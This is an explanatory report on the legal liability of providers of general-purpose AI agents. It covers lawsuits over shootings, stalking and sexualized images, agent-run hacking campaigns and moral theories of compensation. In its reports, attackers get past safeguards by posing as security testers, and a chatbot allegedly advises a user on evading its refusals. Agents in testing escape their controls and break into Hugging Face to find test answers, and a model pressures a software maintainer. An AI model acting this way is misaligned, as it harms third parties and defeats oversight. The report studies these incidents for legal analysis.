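# What Providers of General-Purpose AI Agents Owe to Third-Party Victims of Attacks

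## General-purpose agents, their providers and the basic rules of liability

A general-purpose AI agent is a system that can carry out many kinds of tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies sell these agents to write software, do research and run errands online. Criminals use the same agents to steal and spy, and their victims often have no connection to the company that made the agent. The legal question of what the company owes those victims is new, and US courts have only begun to hear the first large group of injury suits over the models inside these agents.

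One campaign against online shops shows who is involved. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written for the security firm Gambit Security, reconstructs it from a server that the attacker had used. A single operator pointed AI agents at hundreds of retailers and left them to work almost unattended. The agents took the details of at least 600,000 unexpired credit cards from two of those retailers. Anthropic's Claude and models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were among those that ran the attacks, according to *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026). The cardholders were customers of the shops, and their details were stolen regardless of whether they had ever used Claude.

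Anthropic and DeepSeek are the providers in this story. A provider develops a model or agent and makes it available. A deployer is a business that builds a provider's model into its own product, such as an airline with an AI booking assistant. The user gives the agent its instructions. The attacker is whoever sets out to do harm. This is usually the user, but an attacker can also steal a model or take over someone else's account. The cardholders and retailers are third-party victims, meaning they were harmed through an agent they neither used nor bought.

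A victim cannot sue an AI agent, because it has no legal personality and owns nothing. Responsibility therefore has to fall on one of the people or companies involved with it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) notes that a California law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a complete defense.

Some victims have no attacker to blame. Yao describes a software maintainer who rejected an agent's code contribution in February 2026. The agent then reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its user had given it wide freedom and had not read the post. When a person does intend the harm, the provider can argue that somebody else did it, which it cannot argue in the maintainer's case.

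### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

When a user asks a chatbot to draft an email, it produces text and the user decides whether to send it. Yao compares this with telling an agent to book the cheapest flight for next week's conference. The agent may search several airlines, compare prices, enter the payment details and complete the booking before the user looks at the screen again. It breaks the goal into smaller goals and picks a tool for each, such as a web search or running code. Then it checks the results, revises the plan and repeats the process.

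The model at the center of an agent only produces text. Software known as scaffolding or a harness reads the commands in that text, runs them on a computer and feeds the results back to the model. A model that is good at writing code can therefore operate most of what a computer can reach, which is how coding tools turned into general-purpose agents. These agents are now ordinary consumer products. OpenAI began rolling out a system of autonomous agents called Dots inside ChatGPT around the start of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

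An agent can carry out more of a crime than a chatbot can. A chatbot can advise someone who wants to break into websites, but that person still needs the skill and time to use the advice. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. When they found no weakness in one large company's main application, they looked for other systems connected to it and got in that way. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher with nearly three decades in cybersecurity who watched the attacks, was impressed by some of the techniques.

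The provider's product did nearly all the work during those 23 hours, so the defence that it only supplied a tool is weaker than it would be for a search engine. A provider that runs the model on its own servers also has many chances during such a long job to notice what is going on. But an attack is hard to recognise because a security tester hired by Deere would ask an agent to do much the same things.

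### Hosted models and open weights

How much a provider can do about misuse depends heavily on how it releases the model. A model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. In a hosted release, the provider keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users and deployers send requests over the internet. In an open-weight release, the provider posts the weights online for anyone to download.

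*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the safeguards available to a provider that hosts its model. The provider can train the model to refuse certain requests and monitor for attempts to bypass those refusals. It can use software and human reviewers to look for suspicious patterns of use. It can restrict risky capabilities to people whose age or profession it has verified. It can suspend a user, or cut off a deployer and everything that deployer has built on the model. It can also change the model if a flaw turns up after release.

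Of these controls, an open-weight provider keeps only the training, and that control is weak because anyone with modest technical skill can retrain a downloaded copy until it no longer refuses. The provider cannot see who is running the copy, fix it or recall it. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive such tampering, but according to Ramakrishnan they have not yet succeeded. DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its main models, so it cannot supervise a user who runs them on a private machine, though it can supervise the same user on its own online service.

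An open release is not careless in itself. Outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work, particularly studying how a model functions internally, and open models reduce a few large companies' control over the technology. But an open-weight provider has to exercise nearly all of its care before release, in testing the model and deciding whether to publish it at all.

Some arrangements fall in between. Anthropic first gave one powerful recent model to certain parties, including organizations that look after critical infrastructure, and later released it more broadly. OpenAI asks users who want its models for high-risk cybersecurity work to verify their identity. Such trusted access depends on the weights staying secret, so a hosted provider also has to protect them from theft.

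Hosting a model lets a provider intervene but does not guarantee that it will prevent misuse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had examined. Claude, a hosted model, was used in both of the hacking campaigns described above.

### Tort law and the four elements of negligence

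Tort law is the part of private law that lets an injured person sue whoever wrongfully caused the injury for compensation. It differs from criminal law, in which the state prosecutes and punishes, and from regulation, in which an agency sets rules in advance. Sometimes a government sues too. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a case that California's attorney general brought in November 2026 over hacks by OpenAI's agents, in which the plaintiff was the state rather than the owner of a hacked system.

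Judges make most tort law as they decide cases, although legislatures can change it. Each of the 50 US states has its own version, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect the states to split over AI misuse much as they have split over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. New rules come slowly because most viable claims settle before a court rules. Tort law still matters more to AI than to most industries, because the United States has little regulation that binds AI developers in advance, and tort law applies to risky conduct by default, without a new statute.

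The most general claim in tort law is negligence. A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues offer a hypothetical case to test these elements. A company releases a general-purpose AI system without carefully testing how people might misuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses it to build a computer worm, a program that spreads itself from machine to machine, and the worm causes millions of dollars in property damage.

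The question of duty is whether the company had any legal obligation to be careful toward the owners of those machines. The general rule favors the owners, since everyone must take reasonable care not to injure other people, including strangers, or damage their property. Courts are more hesitant to find a duty when the injury results from another person's crime, and their tests for such cases vary.

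Breach means that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Here the plaintiff would point to the missing tests and safeguards, and to competitors' practices, because courts treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

Causation has two parts. The plaintiff must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the company's carelessness; in the hypothetical, the attacker could not have built the worm without the system, or with proper safeguards in place. The plaintiff must also show proximate cause, meaning that the link between the carelessness and the harm is close enough for the law to count. Courts used to accept another person's deliberate crime as a good defense. They now tend to accept it only if the defendant could not have foreseen the crime, and AI companies publish warnings about these kinds of misuse.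 Even so, some courts have protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such lawsuits were bad for society.

Finally, damage means a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Wrecked machines qualify, but a stolen card number may not, because negligence law rarely allows recovery for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without bodily injury or damaged property. Courts usually express this as a limit on the duty of care, but either way the cardholders could prove that a provider had been careless and still recover nothing.

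Two other kinds of claim relax part of this burden. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took all reasonable care. Under product liability, the plaintiff's case centers on a defect in the product, and the rules are strict for some defects and close to negligence for others. Neither clearly covers AI. Courts are slow to add to the short list of activities that carry strict liability, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and no state court has clearly settled whether software counts as a product. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only form of tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers today, and wants courts to build on it. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) agrees that negligence is the default but thinks product liability often suits developers better, because victims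 will struggle to prove what went wrong inside a system that only its maker understands.

### Why contract and claims against the attacker leave a gap

A paying customer has protections that a stranger lacks. The customer can read the terms, demand better ones if the account is large enough, sue if the provider breaks a promise, or switch providers. These protections depend on a contract, which ordinarily gives rights only to the people who made it. A provider's terms may forbid hacking and stalking, but the user makes that promise to the provider, so a stalking victim cannot normally enforce it. The same rule also helps victims, because a clause that caps the provider's liability binds only the user who accepted it. Van der Merwe and colleagues stress that the general duty of care exists independently of contract, and that a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk.

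Market pressure protects third-party victims no better. Buyers pay extra for safety when they are the ones in danger, but a third-party victim buys nothing from the provider and so has no purchase to withhold. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government...* reports that a small group used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies. The citizens in those files could not have picked a safer AI model, and they had little choice about which government held their records.

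Warnings fail against attackers for a similar reason. They work only when the user wants to avoid the harm. Herbosch sensibly argues that a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway should share the blame, so developers should tell users about a system's limits. But a warning that an agent could help someone break into a company gives an attacker a reason to subscribe.

The attacker is the obvious person to sue, and the legal claim is often easy to make because stealing on purpose is a clearer wrong than failing to stop a thief. But victims may struggle to identify the attacker or collect damages. Fagerland watched the Chinese-speaking hacker's agents at work for a couple of weeks, and the public still knows little about the hacker beyond the language. If the attacker lives abroad, a victim who wins in an American court still has to get another country to enforce the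 judgment. The attacker may also have no money. The hacker's whole campaign used roughly $5,000 of AI processing, about $50 for each successful break-in, so someone with little money can now do far more damage than they could ever repay. Many victims will not even reach these problems, because someone whose bank login has been stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

Some plaintiffs can identify the person they accuse. The plaintiff in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* can name her stalker, and the one in Hindustan Times' *'She didn’t act alone'* (2026) accuses his estranged wife of planning to murder him with the chatbot's help. Both have sued OpenAI, so the lack of an identifiable attacker cannot be their whole reason for turning to the provider. The first plaintiff, for example, alleges that OpenAI knew the man was dangerous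 and neither cut him off nor warned her.

Victims sue providers because a provider is easier to find than a hacker and usually has money, but these are poor grounds for making providers pay. A better one is that a provider that hosts the model may have been able to stop the attack. Yet an agent that searches a retailer's website for weaknesses on behalf of a thief will do the same for the retailer's own staff, and Ramakrishnan warns that strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, could push developers to withhold abilities that benefit many people besides their customers. The question is therefore which harms done by someone else a provider should have to prevent or pay for. Preventing harm and paying for it are separate duties. Under strict liability, a provider would pay for an attack that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, while a safe harbor, which protects companies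 that take listed precautions, could leave a victim uncompensated after the provider had done everything the law required.

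## Attacks on people who never used the product

In most of the lawsuits so far, the attacker was a user of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and carried out the violence or harassment in person. In computer break-ins, agents have carried out most of the steps themselves and affected far more people, but few of those victims have sued yet. Court cases are therefore the best source on what a provider knew about a dangerous user, while most of the evidence about agents comes from security researchers and the providers.

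The plaintiffs' claims about OpenAI remain largely untested. Judges have ruled on whether one case must wait for another, which chat logs the public may read, and whether a user's account should stay blocked, but those rulings don't decide what OpenAI owed the people its users hurt.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. Six of the dead were children, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Twenty-seven people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

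OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. She had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence. Employees discussed whether to call the police, but the company decided against it. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and it is retold in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT.

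British Columbia's government makes the more damaging allegation that OpenAI's review team recommended referring her to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. In a letter to the town in the spring, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company had not alerted the police to the banned account and said he was "deeply sorry" about it. The plaintiffs still have to show that the law required OpenAI to alert the police, and that an alert in June would have prevented the shooting the following February.

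They also blame how ChatGPT answered her. Mother Jones published two articles about the conversations in the fall of 2026, the second based on unnamed sources. According to CP24's summary of the articles, the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar on getting around its safeguards, praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer, and later suggested ways to improve it.

OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The company also denies that updates in the fall of 2025 made violent content easier for her to get. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that after a series of cautious answers she complained about the new version and said she would use a different AI tool, and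 that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. These numbers come from OpenAI and do not show what ChatGPT wrote when it did not refuse. Refusals are also automatic, so they do not show whether any employee had noticed the second account.

The full chat logs could settle some of this, but OpenAI and Altman tried to keep them sealed. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the federal district court for Northern California ruled that their reasons were not compelling enough. She allowed only narrow redactions, mainly for tactical advice about explosives and other weapons, and ordered the release of the rest on December 8. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. The company also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of users' electronic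 communications, applies to ChatGPT. Corley described the chatbot's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue in the cases.

Victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia also sued in federal court in San Francisco in September 2026, and says any proceeds will support the town, including building a new school. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province sued in the United States because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the account.

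In September 2026, Weichel reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' suits. OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. It also denies having a duty to warn like the one a psychotherapist can have when a patient threatens an identifiable person. A less redacted version of that argument became public on December 7, and the court has not yet ruled on it.

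### Florida State University

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. The widow of one of the dead says ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. She has argued in federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. DeBois (2026) reported in October, in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*, that a Pennsylvania woman injured in the shooting has also sued in federal court.

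OpenAI's position here differs from the one it can take over Tumbler Ridge, where it had already banned the user. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss one woman's suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the Florida gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the plaintiffs cannot show that anyone at OpenAI had looked at the gunman's use of ChatGPT before the attack, they will have to rely on what ChatGPT wrote or on what the company knew about its users in general.

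Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, separately announced a subpoena to OpenAI in April 2026 over the gunman's alleged use of ChatGPT, and on June 1 he sued the company and Altman in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and Uthmeier seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). It covers much more than the shooting. Uthmeier accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks.

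### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Suzanne Adams, 83, lived with her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, in Greenwich, Connecticut. Police said that Soelberg beat and strangled her in early August 2025 and then killed himself. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued in San Francisco that December. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) describes the suit as the first to tie a chatbot to a homicide. The defendants in First County Bank v. OpenAI include Altman and OpenAI's business partner Microsoft.

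Soelberg had posted hours of video of the conversations on YouTube, so some of the evidence was public from the start. ChatGPT told him that he was not mentally ill. It affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. But the public chats contain no discussion of killing her, and the estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the full history. It is hard to tell from the videos how much ChatGPT contributed to the killing itself, as opposed to the delusions that preceded it.

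Unlike British Columbia's case, which depends on what OpenAI knew about one user, the Adams estate's case is mostly about what the company knew about GPT-4o, a model it released in May 2024. The estate alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to beat Google to market, that Altman personally overrode objections, and that the company loosened safeguards so the model would no longer challenge false premises. When the estate sued, OpenAI did not address the merits of these claims but said it was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognize distress and direct people to help.

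Soelberg's estate has also sued OpenAI, in federal court, and blames ChatGPT for both deaths. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or pause it until the state court had dealt with the bank's suit, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether the model encouraged violence toward Adams in a way that caused her death is a different question from whether it encouraged Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI may have known about one risk but not the other. Seeborg did not decide whether either claim was sound. The distinction matters for third-party victims because a provider's knowledge that a product endangers its users may not prove that it knew of a danger to anyone else.

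### Stalking and sexualized images

A California woman who sued OpenAI as Jane Doe over her former boyfriend's stalking says the company had two chances to stop him. According to her complaint, an automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" in August 2025 and shut it down, but a safety team member reviewed the account the next day, decided the suspension was a mistake and restored it. She alleges that the account contained the names of people he was targeting and a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

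Doe also says that she sent OpenAI a notice of abuse. She says the company acknowledged that the matter was "extremely serious and troubling" but then took no action against the account, as Bloomberg Government reported when she filed the suit.

The man allegedly used GPT-4o to write false clinical reports that portrayed Doe as abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients. She argues that the volume of official-looking documents made this harassment much harder to contain than ordinary harassment. She also alleges that the chatbot encouraged him to send her death threats. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial. He then left a mental health facility, which Doe attributes to a procedural failure by the state.

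OpenAI says it suspended the account on April 8, 2026, when it was first informed of the situation. Doe sued the next day. On April 13, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the man's chat logs by April 17. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports the order and the date OpenAI gave for the suspension.

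The two sides' accounts are hard to reconcile. If OpenAI answered a notice of abuse before April 8, it did not first learn of the problem that day. Doe's lawyers should be able to settle this by producing the company's reply. The order required little of OpenAI, which had already suspended the account. It may also have done little to protect Doe, because Van Rootselaar had got around a ban simply by opening another account.

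Another group of harassment cases involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real women to show them in revealing clothes or nearly naked, and Grok posted the results publicly. Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok made sexualized images of her, at least one from a photograph taken when she was 14, and that it continued after she objected. A proposed class action in federal court in California makes similar claims on behalf of other women.

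xAI owns X, so these images appeared on the provider's own site. That makes it harder for the company to say it could not see what users were doing than it would be for a company whose chatbot answers in private. xAI replied to St. Clair with a suit of its own in Texas, where it says its terms of service require her to bring any dispute. St. Clair had an X account, which gives xAI an argument it would not have against a woman who had never joined the site.

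### Break-ins by coding agents

In the shootings and the stalking, the attacker still had to act on what the chatbot wrote. Anthropic has described two campaigns in which its coding agent, Claude Code, carried out much of the attack. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes the first, in which a criminal used the agent to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish the data unless the victims paid, and some of the demands exceeded $500,000. Anthropic banned the accounts when it discovered the operation.

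The second campaign was espionage, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025). The group used Claude Code against about 30 targets worldwide, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses. Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

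Anthropic says it noticed the espionage in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and brought in the authorities. OpenAI gave no such notice before Tumbler Ridge. But Anthropic's decision was easier because it could see attacks under way against particular organizations, whereas OpenAI would have been reporting a fear about what one person might do. Both campaigns are known mainly through Anthropic, which held the logs and chose what to publish.

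Some later campaigns were larger. The one that hit Deere reached more than 100 companies, and the one against online shops reached hundreds of retailers. Outside investigators reconstructed much of what happened in these attacks and in the break-ins at Mexican government agencies. Their evidence provides good detail about what the agents did, but much less about what anyone at Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek noticed during the attacks.

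No victim of these break-ins appears to have sued the provider of the model. A hacked company that sued would face questions about its own security. Its customers have a more obvious defendant in the company that lost their data, and many will have suffered financial loss alone, which negligence law rarely covers.

### Incidents with no human attacker

OpenAI's agents have also broken into another company's systems without anyone setting out to attack it. In July 2026, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, over roughly two and a half days. Those figures come from California's complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills, and they got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face concluded that the models were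 looking for the answers to the test.

Earlier signs of trouble had appeared inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and California alleges the company ignored them. The damage seems to have been modest. Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets, although OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data. Hugging Face tried to use a leading AI lab's model to defend itself, but the model's safeguards against hacking interfered. The company switched to an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Fortune (2026).

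Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration afterward, and others have filed the lawsuits. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public interest nonprofit sued in a California court. Eight states cited the incident in consumer protection suits filed on October 14, and Iowa added a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

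California followed with a lawsuit on November 16, claiming unfair competition and public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 incidents but admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI says that it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, and that California is singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

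A test by the UK AI Security Institute, also in July 2026, went wrong in a similar way. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had left the model's internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reported that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if told that the target was a real and unrelated person. Anthropic had built the model, but the institute had chosen the test conditions, so a victim would have had to decide which of them to blame.

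| Incident | Who chose the harm | What the provider knew | Type of injury | Status of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | The user | Banned the first account in June 2025 and considered calling the police | Eight killed, 27 injured | Suits by victims and British Columbia in federal court in California; no ruling yet on OpenAI's duty |
| Florida State University, April 2025 | The gunman | OpenAI says it could not have known the plan | Two killed, several wounded | Private suits in federal court; broader state suit in Florida court |
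| Suzanne Adams, August 2025 | Her son | Allegedly, that GPT-4o was unsafe | One killed | Estate suing in state court; in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's estate sue in parallel |
| Jane Doe's stalker, 2025–2026 | The user | Allegedly flagged and restored the account in August 2025, then received her notice of abuse | Harassment and threats | Sued April 2026; temporary order kept the account blocked until a May 6 hearing |
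| Grok images, 2025–2026 | Users of X | Images appeared on its own site; St. Clair says she objected | Sexualized images | St. Clair sued January 2026; xAI sued her in Texas; proposed class action in California |
| Claude Code extortion and espionage, 2025 | A criminal; a group Anthropic links to China | Says it acted when it discovered each campaign | Stolen data, extortion | No known victim suit against Anthropic |
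| Retailers, Deere and others, Mexican agencies | Hackers | Little public evidence | Stolen card details and records, break-ins | No known victim suit against a provider |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No person | Had warning signs weeks earlier | Break-in, five customer datasets accessed | Suits by a nonprofit and California; eight other states cite it |
| UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | No person | The institute, not Anthropic, ran the test | No reported harm | No known suit |

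## Moral responsibility for harm done with one's product

There is no known lawsuit over the Claude Code extortion campaign, but that leaves open whether Anthropic owed the hospitals anything. Philosophers and legal theorists have long argued about similar questions, using airplanes, arms sales and wartime bombing as examples.

An invented case makes their arguments easier to compare. In March, a user tells a provider's hosted agent that he is a security tester with permission to examine a small clinic's network. He has no permission. The agent breaks into the network overnight and copies the patients' records, which the user then sells. In April, the clinic traces the attack and complains to the provider. An employee reads the logs, sees that the clinic is right and leaves the user's account open. In May, the user sends the agent back to copy more records.

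Someone who calls the provider responsible could mean that it should have prevented the break-ins, that it should compensate the clinic, or that it deserves blame. Each can be true without the others. In Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co., a 1910 case, a captain kept a ship tied to someone else's dock through a two-day storm because putting to sea would have been foolhardy. The Minnesota Supreme Court agreed that the captain had no duty to leave and deserved no blame, but still made the ship's owner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. A provider can also deserve blame without owing compensation. If the user had lost interest in April, the provider would still have acted badly by leaving his account open, but there would have been no second loss to pay for.

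### Risks the clinic does not impose in return

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, explained the Vincent decision on the ground that the ship endangered the dock in a way that the dock did not endanger the ship. Fletcher thought people must put up with the risks everyone imposes on everyone else, such as those of ordinary driving. But they can demand compensation for an injury from a nonreciprocal risk, which is greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they impose in return. A pilot imposes such a risk on the people under the flight path. Two pilots in the same airspace endanger each other about equally, so neither owes the other for a collision unless one flew carelessly.

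Applied to the clinic, the argument runs:

1. Anyone who injures others through a nonreciprocal risk owes them compensation, unless there is an excuse.
2. By offering the agent to the public, the provider exposes the clinic to a risk of break-ins, and the clinic exposes the provider to nothing similar.
3. The provider has no excuse.
4. Therefore the provider owes the clinic compensation.

This would cover March as well as May, because it doesn't depend on carelessness. It also doesn't imply that the provider should have kept the agent off the market. Fletcher accepted that society often needs some people to bear more risk than others, and thought they should receive compensation in exchange.

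The second premise is doubtful. The user certainly imposed a nonreciprocal risk on the clinic, but the provider only made the agent available to someone who misused it, unlike a pilot, who flies the airplane himself. In Fletcher's main examples of liability without fault, such as reservoirs, wild animals and blasting, no other person chooses to cause the harm.

Fletcher thought that the owner of a reservoir that flooded a neighbor's mine would not have been strictly liable in textile country, where reservoirs were common. There, neighbors would have had reservoirs of their own and exposed each other to the same risk. A provider who says that offering agents is becoming an ordinary activity is in a different position, because a clinic that uses an agent to book appointments does not expose the provider to burglary.

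Fletcher accepted unavoidable ignorance as an excuse. In one Utah case, blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young, and the court rejected the farmer's claim because nobody could have anticipated it. A provider that publishes reports about hackers using its agent cannot claim that a break-in was unforeseeable, though it might be able to claim this about an entirely new kind of attack. Even if the excuse succeeded, Fletcher held, it would cancel the duty to pay but not the victim's right, and such victims might deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

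*Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate* (Slavny 2024) finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity. Slavny argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both mostly favor the clinic, since the provider could have watched the session and stopped it, and it took the user's subscription fee. The clinic's case would be weaker if it had ignored a known security flaw for a year. Slavny's approach suits AI agents better than Fletcher's because it explains why hosting matters. An open-weight provider imposes the same one-sided risk but has far less power to avoid the harm.

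### Whether the clinic could reasonably object

Fletcher argued mainly against the view that victims should bear their own losses whenever an activity does more good than harm overall. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Fletcher (1986) traced that view to utilitarianism and the principle of reciprocity to Kant. On the utilitarian view, the clinic could lose its claim simply because millions of other people find agents useful.

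T. M. Scanlon's contractualism does not let small benefits add up in this way. Roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. People raise their objections one at a time, and the person with the most to lose has the strongest. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, illustrates this with a choice between killing one man and letting ten million people suffer slight discomfort. His objection wins, because no single person on the other side has a complaint anywhere near as serious. For the clinic, a contractualist could argue:

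1. Providers may offer agents only under rules that nobody affected could reasonably reject.
2. Some clinics will foreseeably suffer break-ins, and they could reasonably reject rules that leave them with the loss if precautions and compensation would cost everyone else much less.
3. Therefore providers may offer agents only under rules that require precautions and compensation.

Contractualists disagree about when to measure a clinic's objection. Suppose there are 100,000 small clinics, and agents give each a one-in-10,000 chance per year of a break-in that costs it $200,000. Beforehand, each clinic faces an expected annual loss of $20, which is trivial next to what many users would lose without agents. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging by these prospects, which is called ex ante contractualism. But about ten clinics a year will lose $200,000 each, even though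 we can't tell in advance which ones. Ex post contractualists count the full loss of the clinics that are hit.

Taken alone, the ex post view has the awkward result of forbidding air travel, because falling debris will eventually maim someone on the ground. The ex ante view permits air travel but does not easily explain what we owe the person who gets maimed. Endörfer imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to debris. The risk was one in a million, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Before anyone is hit, giving 50 cents to everyone under the flight path is worth as much as promising $500,000 to whoever is hit. Yet it would be callous to give Jeb only 50 cents after he loses his arm. Endörfer therefore prefers the ex post view, and argues that it need not forbid flying if the injured receive enough compensation.

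The dispute may matter less than it seems for the clinic's financial losses. If insurers sold cover at the expected cost, a clinic could spend its $20 on a policy and end up in much the same position under either scheme. Patients can't protect themselves this way, because full compensation leaves people no worse off than if the harm had never happened, and no payment makes a leaked psychiatric record private again. On the ex post view, they therefore have a strong claim to prevention.

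Contractualism is less helpful on who should pay. Endörfer uses "compensation" broadly to mean whatever we owe people like Jeb, even if nobody has wronged them. A tax on users could fund this just as well as the provider could, so justifying making the provider pay requires a further argument, often an economic one.

Unlike Jeb, the clinic probably also gains from the risky activity. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) notes that agents could bring security testing to organizations that cannot afford it now. It also reports that, after starting to use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Those fixes make a clinic that uses Firefox safer.

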